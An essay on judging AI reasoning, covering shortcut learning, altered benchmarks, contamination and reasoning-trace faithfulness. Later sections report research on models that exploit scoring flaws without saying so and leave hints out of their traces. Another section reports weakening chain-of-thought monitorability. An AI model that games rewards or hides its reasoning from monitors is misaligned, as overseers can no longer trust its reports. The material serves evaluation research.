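Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared a deep neural network with an older kind of classifier that uses statistics about small patches of a picture. Both programs label the objects in photographs. On a standard benchmark of 9,963 photographs, they were almost equally good at finding horses. The network scored 81.60 out of 100 and the older classifier scored 80.45.

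The researchers then used a method that colours each part of a picture by how much it contributed to the program's answer. For the network, the parts that contributed most were mostly the horse and rider. For the older classifier, they were often in the bottom left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a small line of text naming their source. The classifier no longer found a horse when the researchers erased this tag from a horse picture, and it did find one when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari. The network's answers hardly changed when they removed the tag. People had used the benchmark for almost a decade without noticing the tags.

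The tag can't account for the whole score, since four-fifths of the horse pictures didn't have one. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that the classifier also used wooden hurdles and other signs of a riding competition, and sometimes the horse and rider themselves. The score of 80.45 came from a mixture of rules, some much better than others. The network also used a shortcut. It needed square pictures, so the researchers had filled in the edges by repeating the border pixels, and the network learned to use plain blue edges as a sign of an aeroplane.

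Shortcuts of this kind matter more in medicine. Geirhos and colleagues describe a program that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal marker on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had more cases than others. Mitchell describes a program that classified skin tumours partly by whether the photograph included a ruler, because rulers were more common in photographs of malignant tumours.

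### Guessing from shared words

Programs that work with text can use shortcuts too. In *natural language inference*, a program reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A program could get this right by working out who paid whom, or just by checking that every word of the second sentence appears in the first.

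In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that programs were using this word-overlap rule, because it usually gave the right answer in a popular training set. The rule was right for 2,158 pairs in the set and wrong for 261, so a program that relied on it would have been right on 89% of the pairs where the rule applied.

They therefore generated thousands of new pairs from templates. In half of the word-overlap pairs, the first sentence did imply the second. In the other half it didn't, as with "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors". They tested four programs, including BERT, which was one of the best language models of the time:

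| Program | Usual test | Overlap pairs where the rule is right | Overlap pairs where the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DA, which ignores word order | 72% | 99% | 1% |
| ESIM, which reads words in sequence | 77% | 98% | 1% |
| SPINN, which uses grammatical structure | 67% | 96% | 2% |
| BERT | 84% | 95% | 16% |

BERT scored 95% on one kind of overlap pair and 16% on the other. A program that nearly always answered "yes" when the words matched would get scores like these, whereas a program that guessed would get about half of each kind right. The pattern of errors is therefore much better evidence of the rule than the average of about 56%, which is close to what guessing would produce.

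McCoy and colleagues then retrained the programs with 30,000 extra pairs built from the same templates, which made the training set about 8% larger. BERT now got practically all of the test pairs right. To find out whether it had learned the intended rule, they retrained it again and left some kinds of pair out of the extra set. One kind was passive sentences that do imply the second sentence, such as "The authors were supported by the tourists" and "The tourists supported the authors". BERT had originally got all of these right, but after this retraining it got none right. It seems to have replaced its old shortcut with a new one, answering "no" to passive sentences, probably because every passive sentence in the extra pairs had that answer.

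The extra training did help with some problems of a different kind. On short sentences that compared two things, written by other researchers, BERT's score on the pairs where the overlap rule fails rose from 28% to 73%. On longer ones it rose only from 26% to 33%.

### Why altered problems tell us more

Bayes' rule, the odds formula applied earlier to Clever Hans, explains why a few altered problems can be worth hundreds of familiar ones. Suppose an examiner is considering two hypotheses: that a system uses a sound method, and that it uses a shortcut. With some invented but plausible success rates, each answer changes the odds between them as follows:

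| | Familiar items | Altered items |
|---|---|---|
| Sound method gets right | 95% | 90% |
| Shortcut gets right | 90% | 30% |
| Effect of one correct answer on the odds | × 1.06 | × 3 |
| Effect of ten correct answers | × 1.7 | × 59,049 |
| Effect of one wrong answer | ÷ 2 | ÷ 7 |

Ten correct answers to familiar items favour the sound method over a shortcut by only 1.7 to 1, so an examiner who thought a shortcut likely beforehand should still think it likely. Ten correct answers to altered items favour the sound method by about 59,000 to 1, and nine correct answers with one wrong still favour it by about 2,800 to 1.

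The sound method also makes mistakes, so the fairest comparison is between typical runs. At these rates, a system that uses the sound method would typically need about 660 familiar items, but only about 14 altered ones, to reach odds of 59,000 to 1.

The multiplication assumes that the items are independent once the method is fixed, so getting one right doesn't make the same system more or less likely to get the next one right. Ten versions of one question can easily break this assumption, just as questions from a shared template undermine Shieber's bound. In the worst case, ten correct answers then multiply the odds by only 3.

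The calculation also compares only two hypotheses. A better shortcut that gets 90% of the altered items right would do as well as the sound method, and no number of these items would distinguish the two. For example, BERT got the altered pairs right after its first retraining, and only a further change showed that it might still be using a shortcut.

Psychologists who study children routinely vary their problems for this reason. Mitchell reports that the cognitive scientist Michael Frank has proposed that AI researchers do the same, giving several versions of each item and systematically varying the concept behind it. In one test, GPT-4 solved nearly all of 40 problems about false beliefs, such as what someone will think is in a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". When other researchers ran more carefully controlled versions, they concluded that GPT-4 and other models were relying on "shallow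 heuristics".

### Contamination

Memorisation may explain a perfect score on familiar items better than the sound method does. A system that has memorised the answer key gets 100% of them right, while the sound method in the example gets 95% right. Ten correct answers out of ten therefore favour memorisation by about 1.7 to 1.

*Contamination* is the presence of test questions, or near copies of them, in a model's training data. OpenAI tried to rule it out for GPT-4 by searching the training data for strings of text from the tests. According to Mitchell, this can miss questions that are very similar but not identical. Critics found that GPT-4, whose training data ended in 2021, did much better on coding problems published before that year than on those published afterwards. Contamination would produce this gap, but the later problems might also have been harder.

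Comparing models with people can help to rule out the possibility that one test was harder than another. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, noted that human candidates scored higher on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination than on the 2024 one, while the language models they tested scored lower. The 2024 questions had been public for longer, so the models were more likely to have trained on them. The researchers offered this only as a possible explanation, and the comparison is limited because different people sat the exam each year.

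A model can also train on thousands of questions of the same kind without ever seeing the ones on the test. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) compare a model that has seen three school maths problems with one that has seen 10,000. The first may have to work out how to solve its fourth problem, while the second may solve its 10,001st by something like muscle memory. They would call only the first process reasoning, which they define as a search through intermediate steps, where the number and choice of steps depend on what the search has found so far.

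Changing the names and numbers in a problem is enough to catch a model that has memorised answers. A model that has learned a routine for that kind of problem will still pass, and to find out whether it can do more, an examiner has to change the steps that the problem requires. Relying on a routine doesn't mean that a model can't do the sums, since people such as experienced accountants also solve familiar kinds of problems by habit.

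### School maths with new names and numbers

The best-known test of this kind is *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024). It is based on GSM8K, then a popular benchmark of school maths problems that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The researchers turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates, with slots for the names and numbers, and conditions to keep the answers sensible. They filled in each template 50 times to make 5,000 new questions, and tested 25 models.

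They also made harder versions by adding conditions. In one question, a 60-minute call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, for a total of $31. In a harder version, the price falls again to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, so the total is $24. Another version keeps that drop and adds a 25% discount on bills over $10, which brings the total to $18.

In the last set of problems, the researchers added a remark that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct answer is 190. Two of the models, including OpenAI's o1-mini, subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

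| Model | 100 original questions | New names and numbers | Two more conditions | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0% | 91.7% | 72.4% | 54.1% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were not capable of genuine logical reasoning and were trying to "replicate the reasoning steps observed in their training data". Some columns support this much more than others. New names and numbers made little difference to the stronger models and almost none to GPT-4o. Extra conditions made the problems harder, which would lower anyone's score. The irrelevant remark produced the most striking result, because it leaves the sum unchanged and even o1-preview lost about 15 points compared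 with the version without it.

The researchers also emphasised how much a model's score varied between the 50 sets of 100 questions. For Gemma2-9B, the best and worst sets were more than 12 points apart. They thought that a schoolchild who understood the maths would not vary so much, but they tested no schoolchildren. A child who made careless slips on one question in five would vary at least as much, because chance alone would give the child's scores a standard deviation of 4 points, compared with 3 for Gemma2-9B.

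### The re-evaluation of GSM-Symbolic

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test on 20 of the original models, all with openly available parameters. The 5,000 new questions are far from independent because they come from only 100 originals. The researchers therefore used a statistical model that gives each original question its own difficulty, and estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole families of questions. Only 8 of the 20 models' scores changed significantly when the names and numbers changed.

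Długosz and colleagues also found that the numbers in the new questions tended to be larger, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had said that the range did not increase significantly. Once they allowed for this, the change in score was no longer significant for four of the eight models. Some of the apparent failure to reason may have been difficulty calculating with larger numbers.

They then gave the eight models differently worded instructions and worked examples. In some versions, the model had to write a short program that another piece of software would run, so that it didn't have to do the arithmetic itself. The results suggested several different causes:

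- Phi-2 still did worse on the new questions when it answered in ordinary language, but not when it wrote programs. Its main trouble was probably arithmetic.
- Gemma-2b did better on the new questions, relative to the old ones, if the examples first listed the given quantities and what to find. It may have been losing track of which number belonged to which thing.
- Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral did significantly worse on the new questions only with the original instructions, and larger numbers seemed to matter less to them. The researchers could explain this only by patterns learned in training.
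- Llama-3-8B often gave no answer at all when the instructions changed, perhaps because it could not follow an unfamiliar format and solve a problem at the same time.

Długosz and colleagues call these explanations hypotheses, since they observed only the models' answers. A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't prove that a model was unaffected, because 100 original questions may be too few to detect a small drop. They did not repeat the test with irrelevant remarks, so their criticism does not apply to the most striking result of 2024.

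### Puzzles that get longer

Another way to vary a problem is to make it longer without changing the rules. *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee and colleagues, does this with four puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi. In that puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks it takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the minimum number of moves.

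The researchers tested models that write a long reasoning trace before answering, such as OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model tried every size of puzzle 25 times, and a simulator checked the moves. Scores fell as the puzzles grew, and beyond a certain size every model scored close to zero. Near that point, the models began to write shorter traces, although most were still well below their length limit. Giving them the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi did not help.

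Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the experiment had confused reasoning with typing. A model has to list every move, at about ten tokens each, and a single slip makes the whole answer wrong. The effect of both depends on the number of disks. The last column supposes that a model gets each move right with a probability of 99.9%:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens needed for the list | Chance of a list with no mistakes |
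|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 0.03% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 could write at most 64,000 tokens, so they could not have listed the moves for 13 disks. But most models failed before nine disks, as Lawsen acknowledges, and the list for eight disks uses only a small part of the limit. Occasional mistakes on single moves don't explain the results very well either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost always right with five disks, which fits a success rate of about 99.9% per move. At that rate it should still have solved most puzzles with eight disks, yet almost none of the solutions in its traces were correct for eight or more disks.

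Lawsen suggests that the models were choosing to stop, and quotes one that broke off a solution "to avoid making this too long". This would also explain the shorter traces, but not the wrong moves near the start. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but made a mistake within the first 50 with twelve.

The reply also found a plain mistake in the River Crossing puzzle, in which pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat, under rules about who can be left with whom. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, but Shojaee and colleagues marked the models wrong for not finding one, so those items should not count. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already failed with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues thought that larger River Crossing puzzles might be rare on the web, so that the models had seldom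 seen them in training. If so, familiarity mattered more than the length of the solution, since the same model could manage 31 moves in the Tower of Hanoi.

To test reasoning separately from typing out every move, Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the moves for a 15-disk Tower of Hanoi. They were nearly always right, although Lawsen ran only a few trials and calls them preliminary. The models could therefore produce a correct general procedure, but they could have memorised it, because the puzzle is a standard exercise in programming textbooks and its solution is only a few lines long. The result doesn't show that they could have worked it out.

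### Tests on later models

All of these models are old by late 2026 standards, and results from newer tests are more mixed. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) altered the 100 questions behind GSM-Symbolic in several ways, including by adding distracting material. Only GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, did far worse with the distracting material. The stronger models also handled most changes of wording and format well. The weakness that Mirzadeh's group found with irrelevant remarks was therefore not a permanent feature of language models.

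The reason newer models do better is less clear. GSM-Symbolic's templates and questions have been public since 2024, so later models may have trained on them. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) used the benchmark to compare models that reasoned in words with models that wrote and ran programs. Repeatedly writing and running programs did not make the models more robust than reasoning in words. But the advantage of words could have come from better reasoning or from familiarity with the questions, and the study could not separate these explanations. An examiner can easily put new numbers into the old templates. This stops a model from relying on memorised answers, but not from using a routine it learned for those 100 kinds of problem.

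*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) used much harder problems, from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examinations, and altered their presentation in 13 ways. Average accuracy fell by 3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 8% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 52% for Anthropic's Claude 4.6 Opus. Models with openly available parameters also lost a lot of accuracy, and some, such as Qwen3, fell to zero on certain tasks.

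The GPT-5.4 result is good evidence against the idea that a model can solve these problems only in the exact form it has seen before. The failures are harder to interpret. All the models did fairly well when the changes replaced words with others. The open models had the most trouble when the changes distorted the text or encoded it visually. A model may fail such an item because it can't solve the problem or because it can't make out what the problem is.

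### Performance and competence

Linguists and psychologists distinguish *competence*, what someone is able to do, from *performance*, what they actually do on a given occasion. A person who knows how to add may still get a sum wrong when tired, distracted or faced with bad handwriting. The psychologist Chaz Firestone has argued that comparisons between people and machines need the same distinction. A machine may fail because of the form of the test rather than because it lacks the ability the test is meant to measure.

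A good alteration has to make the shortcut fail while barely reducing the accuracy of the sound method. With the original rates in the Bayesian example, ten wrong answers to altered items would favour the shortcut over the sound method by 282 million to 1. But if the altered items are so hard to read that even a system with a sound method gets only 35% of them right, while the shortcut still gets 30%, ten wrong answers favour the shortcut by only about 2 to 1. Ten right answers would favour the sound method by less than 5 to 1.

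Giving the altered problems to people can show whether they are harder for people too. McCoy and colleagues gave them to 95 people recruited online, who got 76% right. People from the same source had scored 92% on the usual test in an earlier study, so the altered problems were harder for people as well, though three trained linguists got 97%. Some of the problems contained sentences that are known to mislead readers. In one experiment, people read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic", and some of them answered yes when asked if Jerry had played the violin.

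The people recruited online got 75% right when the first sentence implied the second and 77% right when it did not, so their errors came from finding the sentences confusing rather than from using a shortcut. BERT relied on the words in the sentences, and its errors were almost all in one of these two cases. Judged by total scores alone, the people might also have seemed to be using a shortcut.

Another check is to change the form of the test again while keeping the problem the same. Phi-2 no longer had trouble with the new questions when it could write programs, which suggests it had been able to work out what to calculate. Llama-3-8B's empty answers are weak evidence about its maths ability because they don't show whether it could have solved the problems.

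Failing every item on a test does not prove that a system lacks the underlying ability. BERT misjudged every pair of sentences in which the subject and object swapped places, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". Yet earlier research had found that it was good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires some way of telling subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues concluded that BERT most likely had the information it needed, but that its training had not made clear how to use that information for inference.

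## Whether written reasoning shows how an answer was reached

In tests that vary a problem, examiners mostly grade the final answer. A reasoning trace gives them more to grade, but like the remarks of Newell and Simon's student, it is only indirect evidence of how the answer was reached.

### Valid traces and faithful traces

A reasoning trace is *valid* if its steps follow from one another and support the answer. It is *faithful* if it describes what actually led the model to its answer. Anyone who knows the subject can tell from the text whether a trace is valid, but not whether it is faithful, because that depends on what happened inside the model.

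Written reasoning can be correct without showing how the answer was reached. Suppose a box that gets its answer to 17 × 24 from a clerk also prints "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, 340 + 68 = 408". Every step is correct, but the box performed none of them. Researchers at Anthropic found a similar case in a language model, which described the school method of carrying after adding two numbers in another way.

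A trace can also be faithful without being valid. Suppose a program multiplies in two parts but has errors in its tables, so it gets 350 and 58 and adds them to make 408. If it prints exactly those steps, the trace accurately shows how the program reached its answer, even though the arithmetic is wrong.

The second program also gave the right answer. Marking the answer and the reasoning separately gives four combinations, which Shukla, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models*, use to classify a model's solutions. For 17 × 24, they might look like this:

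| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sound steps | 340 + 68 = 408. Answer: 408 | 340 + 68 = 408. Answer: 480 |
| Faulty steps | 350 + 58 = 408. Answer: 408 | 340 + 58 = 398. Answer: 398 |

In the bottom left, two mistakes cancel out. Shukla and colleagues call this a silent failure, because an examiner who marks only answers won't notice it, and the same mistakes may not cancel out on the next problem. In the top right, the work is sound but the model miscopied the result. Strictly, that trace as a whole isn't valid, because it doesn't support the answer given, but the model had less trouble with multiplication than you would guess from its mark of zero.

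### How often right answers come with bad reasoning

Silent failures seem to be rare on some tasks and common on others. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared two tasks. One was a set of 500 mathematics problems. In the other, a model had to read two replies to the same request, critique them, and choose the one people had preferred.

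On the mathematics problems, right answers with bad reasoning were "extremely low" in frequency for every model. On the choices between two replies, they were common:

| Model | Right choice with a flawed critique |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.10% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33.62% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Distilled-Qwen-7B | 44.24% |

In one example, a model compares two replies to a request to explain the causes of the French Revolution. It correctly prefers the first, but writes that both are factually accurate and that the first is better organised. The human reviewer had preferred the first because the second contained historical errors.

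Wang and colleagues explain the difference by guessing. A model with no good reason for its choice will still be right half the time when there are only two options, whereas a wild guess at the answer to a mathematics problem will almost never be right. To see how large the effect can be, suppose a model reasons soundly on 60% of questions, always gets those right, and picks at random on the rest:

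| Possible answers | Right overall | Right answers that were guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 25% |
| 4 | 70% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 60.04% | 0.07% |

The last row fits the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. People who train models on mathematics already act on this. According to Wang and colleagues, they often remove multiple-choice and true-or-false questions or rewrite them so the model has to fill in the answer.

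A large number of possible answers makes a correct guess unlikely, but a model can still be right without reasoning well. It can write a memorised answer, such as 385, after any argument, or use a shortcut that is right far more often than chance. The table therefore gives a lower bound on how often bad reasoning might lead to a right answer.

The measurements are also somewhat uncertain because a model did the grading. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the mathematics solutions with reference solutions, and the critiques with what human reviewers had written. A critique that made a sound point the reviewer had missed could count as flawed, which would make the figures for the second task too high. Wang and colleagues tested the grading on 49 critiques that they had labelled by hand. Gemini's grades matched their labels on 45, but on only 36 when it graded without seeing the human critiques. This check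 didn't cover the mathematics solutions, where a correct answer might lead the grader to overlook a bad step.

### Answers and full proofs

Mathematics competitions that ask for proofs give a better view of the reasoning, because there is no final number to get right. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave leading models the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad shortly after the contest, before the models could have trained on them. Human experts marked the proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about 25% of the points, and every other model earned less than 5%, although several of these models did very well on competitions that ask only for a number. When models marked the proofs instead, the scores were up to 20 times too high.

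Models have since improved on these low scores. In July 2025, a version of Google's Gemini wrote full proofs for five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the competition's own markers gave it 35 of the 42 points. By 2026, the strongest models could solve open problems in research mathematics by themselves. But anyone who judged the models of early 2025 by their numerical answers would have badly overestimated their proofs, and using a model to grade those proofs would not have corrected the mistake.

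### Whether graders notice

Models as markers are still a weak point. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, tested whether graders can find bad reasoning when the answer is right. They took mathematics problems with correct solutions and damaged the reasoning in one of four ways, which gave them 1,001 items:

- *Missing premises*: they deleted a fact from the question, so that it had no solution, but the written solution went on using that fact.
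- *Shuffled reasoning*: they put the steps in a random order.
- *Missing reasoning*: they removed a step that the solution needed.
- *Circular reasoning*: they had a model write a pompous solution that asserted the answer without deriving it.

Sun and colleagues had nine models grade the solutions from 0 to 3, with instructions and examples for marking down such flaws. They counted a damaged solution as detected if it scored below 3. They also gave the task to four systems built for judging and to 195 people, who saw only items based on school-level problems.

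| Grader | Damaged solutions detected |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1 | 25.2% |
| GPT-5 | 51.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 53.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.4% |
| The four specialised judges | 41.6% to 67.8% |
| People, on school-level items | 74.5% |

All nine models could solve at least 94.7% of the original problems. As graders, they also caught at least 97.4% of solutions in which both the reasoning and the answer were wrong. They had trouble only when the reasoning was wrong but the answer was right. Their written reasoning suggests that this happened because they often solved the problem on their own, saw that the answers matched, and then passed over the faulty steps or made excuses for them. In one problem, a cyclist rides 60 miles and stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The solution subtracts 20 from 60 to get 40, then gives the distance between the stops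 as 25 miles without subtracting the 15. DeepSeek R1 wrote that the student must have done that subtraction "internally".

Sun and colleagues also took damaged solutions that four smaller models had passed and added 1 to the final answer, leaving the steps unchanged. The models then reversed their verdict in 50.5% to 87.3% of cases. This is good evidence that the answer affects the verdict, but weaker evidence that the models were ignoring the steps, because a model that checked each step and missed the original flaw could still notice that the final number no longer fitted.

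The comparison with the models overstates how well people did. People marked down 74.5% of the damaged solutions, but they also marked down 16.9% of the perfect ones, and no model marked down more than 9.5% of the perfect ones. People were also given easier problems, and the models did worse on harder ones. Some of the "flaws" are also matters of taste. Many teachers would accept the cyclist solution, and GPT-5.4 gave a shuffled solution full marks with the explanation that its order was "not ideal" but its logic was fine. Deleting a premise is a fairer test, because a solution that uses a number with no source is wrong by any standard.

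These results make the "extremely low" finding on the mathematics problems less reassuring than it first seems. Wang and colleagues' grader had reference solutions for comparison, which should have helped, but it was grading solutions with right answers, where graders miss the most errors.

### Rewards for answers and rewards for steps

Training may explain why models are better at reaching answers than at checking the reasoning behind them. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a problem several times, a scoring rule gives each attempt a reward, and training adjusts the model to make the better-scoring attempts more likely. The usual rule for mathematics scores only the final answer, giving 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Another kind of rule scores each step of the reasoning.

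The two rules can rank the same attempts in opposite orders. If the reference solution for 17 × 24 contains the results 340, 68 and 408, the attempt with 350, 58 and 408 gets the full reward for its answer but only a third of the reward for its steps. The attempt with correct steps and the miscopied answer 480 gets the full reward for its steps but none for its answer. Training only on answers therefore rewards cancelling mistakes as much as correct work.

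Step rewards can help, but only as much as the rule for scoring a step is any good. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained a very small model on school maths problems with several mixtures of the two:

| Reward | Right answers, 1,319 questions | Valid traces, 45 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 53.75% | 40% |
| Steps only | 63.73% | 22% |
| 90% steps, 10% answers | 61.10% | 60% |

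Rewarding steps gave more right answers. Palandye and colleagues write in their summary that it also gave better steps, but their figures show the opposite for the model trained on steps alone. Its traces were the longest and the least valid, and they often contradicted themselves. This makes sense given the scoring rule, which checked whether each number matched one in the reference solution but not whether one step followed from another. The sample of 45 traces is small, and a model judged them, so the exact order of the last column may not mean much. Still, rewarding steps does not necessarily reward reasoning.

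Rules that score steps without a reference solution can give flawed reasoning a high score. To avoid paying people to label every step, developers often have a model continue from each step several times and use the share of continuations that reach the right answer as the step's score. If six of eight continuations succeed, the step gets 0.75. But a strong model can repair a gap or muddle left by earlier steps and still succeed, so the score partly measures the answer instead of the step. Sun and colleagues suspect this is why the specialised judges, some of which are trained on such scores, did so poorly on missing reasoning.

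Wang and colleagues combined the rewards differently. Their rule gives 0 for a wrong choice, 1 for a right choice, and a bonus if the critique also makes the points that a human reviewer made. In their experiments, models trained with the bonus also made more right choices than models trained on choices alone.

### Hints that the trace leaves out

Better rewards and graders would help with validity, but they wouldn't show that a trace is faithful. The best-known evidence on faithfulness comes from experiments in which researchers ask a model the same question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer only when the hint is there, the hint influenced it, and the researchers can check whether the trace mentions the hint.

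*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) tested whether two early models mentioned hints that influenced their answers when they wrote out their reasoning. In one version, the user suggested a wrong answer. In another, the correct option in every worked example in the prompt was (A). Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported the answer the hint favoured, and only one mentioned the hint.

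One question was whether it was plausible that the footballer Wayne Rooney "shot from outside the eighteen". Without a hint, the model wrote that shooting from outside the 18-yard box is part of football, and answered that it was plausible. With a hint that it was implausible, the model wrote that "the eighteen" probably referred to American football or golf, and answered that it was implausible. A reader who saw only the second trace would think the model lacked knowledge of football.

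In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with models trained to write long reasoning traces. They used six kinds of hint, including a professor's recommendation, an answer in computer code attached to the question, and an answer described as coming from unauthorised access to a system. They counted only the cases in which the model changed its answer to the hinted one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. On average, the traces that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it.

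At these rates, a trace that doesn't mention a hint is only weak evidence that the model didn't use it. Suppose an examiner thinks there is a 50% chance that Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, then finds no mention of it in the trace. The trace would omit the hint 75% of the time if the model had used it, and nearly always if it hadn't, so the examiner's estimate should drop only to about 43%. A trace that does mention using the hint is much more informative, because a model is unlikely to describe using a hint that made no difference.

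Chen and colleagues also trained a model on tasks where it could earn the reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of solving the problem. The model learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six tasks it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. When the reward depends only on the answer, training does not encourage written reasoning that reports where the answer came from.

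Nwadike and colleagues report that Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object to treating a trace as unfaithful because it leaves out a hint. They argue that these experiments require a trace to be *complete*, when it might leave something out and still play a real part in producing the answer. In the Rooney example, the hint may have led the model to write about American football, and those words may then have led it to "implausible". The trace would be part of the process even though it omitted the hint. Similarly, someone can follow an argument step by step without knowing that a friend's remark made them look for it. This is a fair point about the word "faithful", but it doesn't help an examiner who wants to know whether the model could have answered without the hint, which is usually what matters for a question about correct answers.

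### Solving problems without writing anything

A model may not need its written reasoning at all to reach an answer. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, which tests new models before their release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that let people follow what AI systems are doing are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

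One of these changes is that models can solve harder problems without visible working. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra did this with problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The models the institute tested before could solve only problems that would take such a student about six minutes.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) attributes models' ability to solve problems without written steps partly to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The better a model predicts, the more problems it can solve this way, and some changes in network design also help. Reinforcement learning can make models better at controlling what their reasoning traces contain. OpenAI concludes that traces will become a less reliable way to monitor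 models as they improve.

These findings remove a reason for trusting a reasoning trace, though they don't show that any particular trace is unfaithful. When a problem was far too hard for a model to solve without writing, a correct answer after a long trace was good evidence that the writing had helped produce it. If the model could have solved the problem without writing, the trace might contain the steps that produced the answer, or the model might have written it about an answer it already had.

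### The case for grading traces

Even so, Nwadike and colleagues argue that researchers who want to measure reasoning should grade traces instead of answers. Researchers usually can't look inside the leading models instead, because the companies that own them keep their parameters secret. Nwadike and colleagues compare this with the case of the physicist Stephen Hawking, who could reason as well as ever after he lost his speech but needed a device before anyone else could follow his reasoning.

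They also expect to find reasoning in the trace because a language model does a fixed amount of calculation for each token it writes, so it can work longer on a harder problem only by writing more tokens. They define reasoning as a search that may need ten steps or ten thousand, and a long enough search has to continue in the trace.

One proposal is that researchers state how strong their evidence is, using three levels. At the lowest level, a study reports only how many answers were right. At the next, it also prints the model's reasoning traces but doesn't test them. This counts as weak evidence under the proposal because the traces may be rationalisations. At the highest level, the study checks the steps. The proposal includes two scores for these checks, the average share of steps that are correct and the share of traces with no incorrect steps. If a model writes two traces of four steps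 each, and one of the eight steps is wrong, it gets 87.5% on the first score and 50% on the second.

Sun and colleagues' results matter for the choice of checker. A study could reach the highest level by having a model mark the steps, and the model might pass half of the bad traces that end in right answers. Nwadike and colleagues partly allow for this by preferring mechanical checks, such as running the arithmetic or a proof checker, and treating a model's verdict as weaker evidence. With mechanical checks, their proposal is a clear improvement on counting answers, because it catches mistakes that cancel out and gives credit for sound work with a slip at the end. It works best in mathematics and programming, where such checks exist.

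One way to test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful is to change a step and see whether the answer changes with it. Suppose a model working out 17 × 24 writes that 17 × 20 is 340, and someone edits this to 350. If the model then answers 418, it was using that step. If it still answers 408, it may have been ignoring its written reasoning, or it may have noticed the error and corrected it. Lanham and colleagues (2023) made edits of this sort in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* and found that models often gave the same answer after large changes to their reasoning.

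Another limit of the test is that an edit can show that a step mattered, but not that the trace includes everything that mattered. The hint experiments exposed this kind of omission. Editing the sentence about American football might well have changed the model's verdict on Rooney, so that trace could pass the test even though the model would never have written it without the hint.

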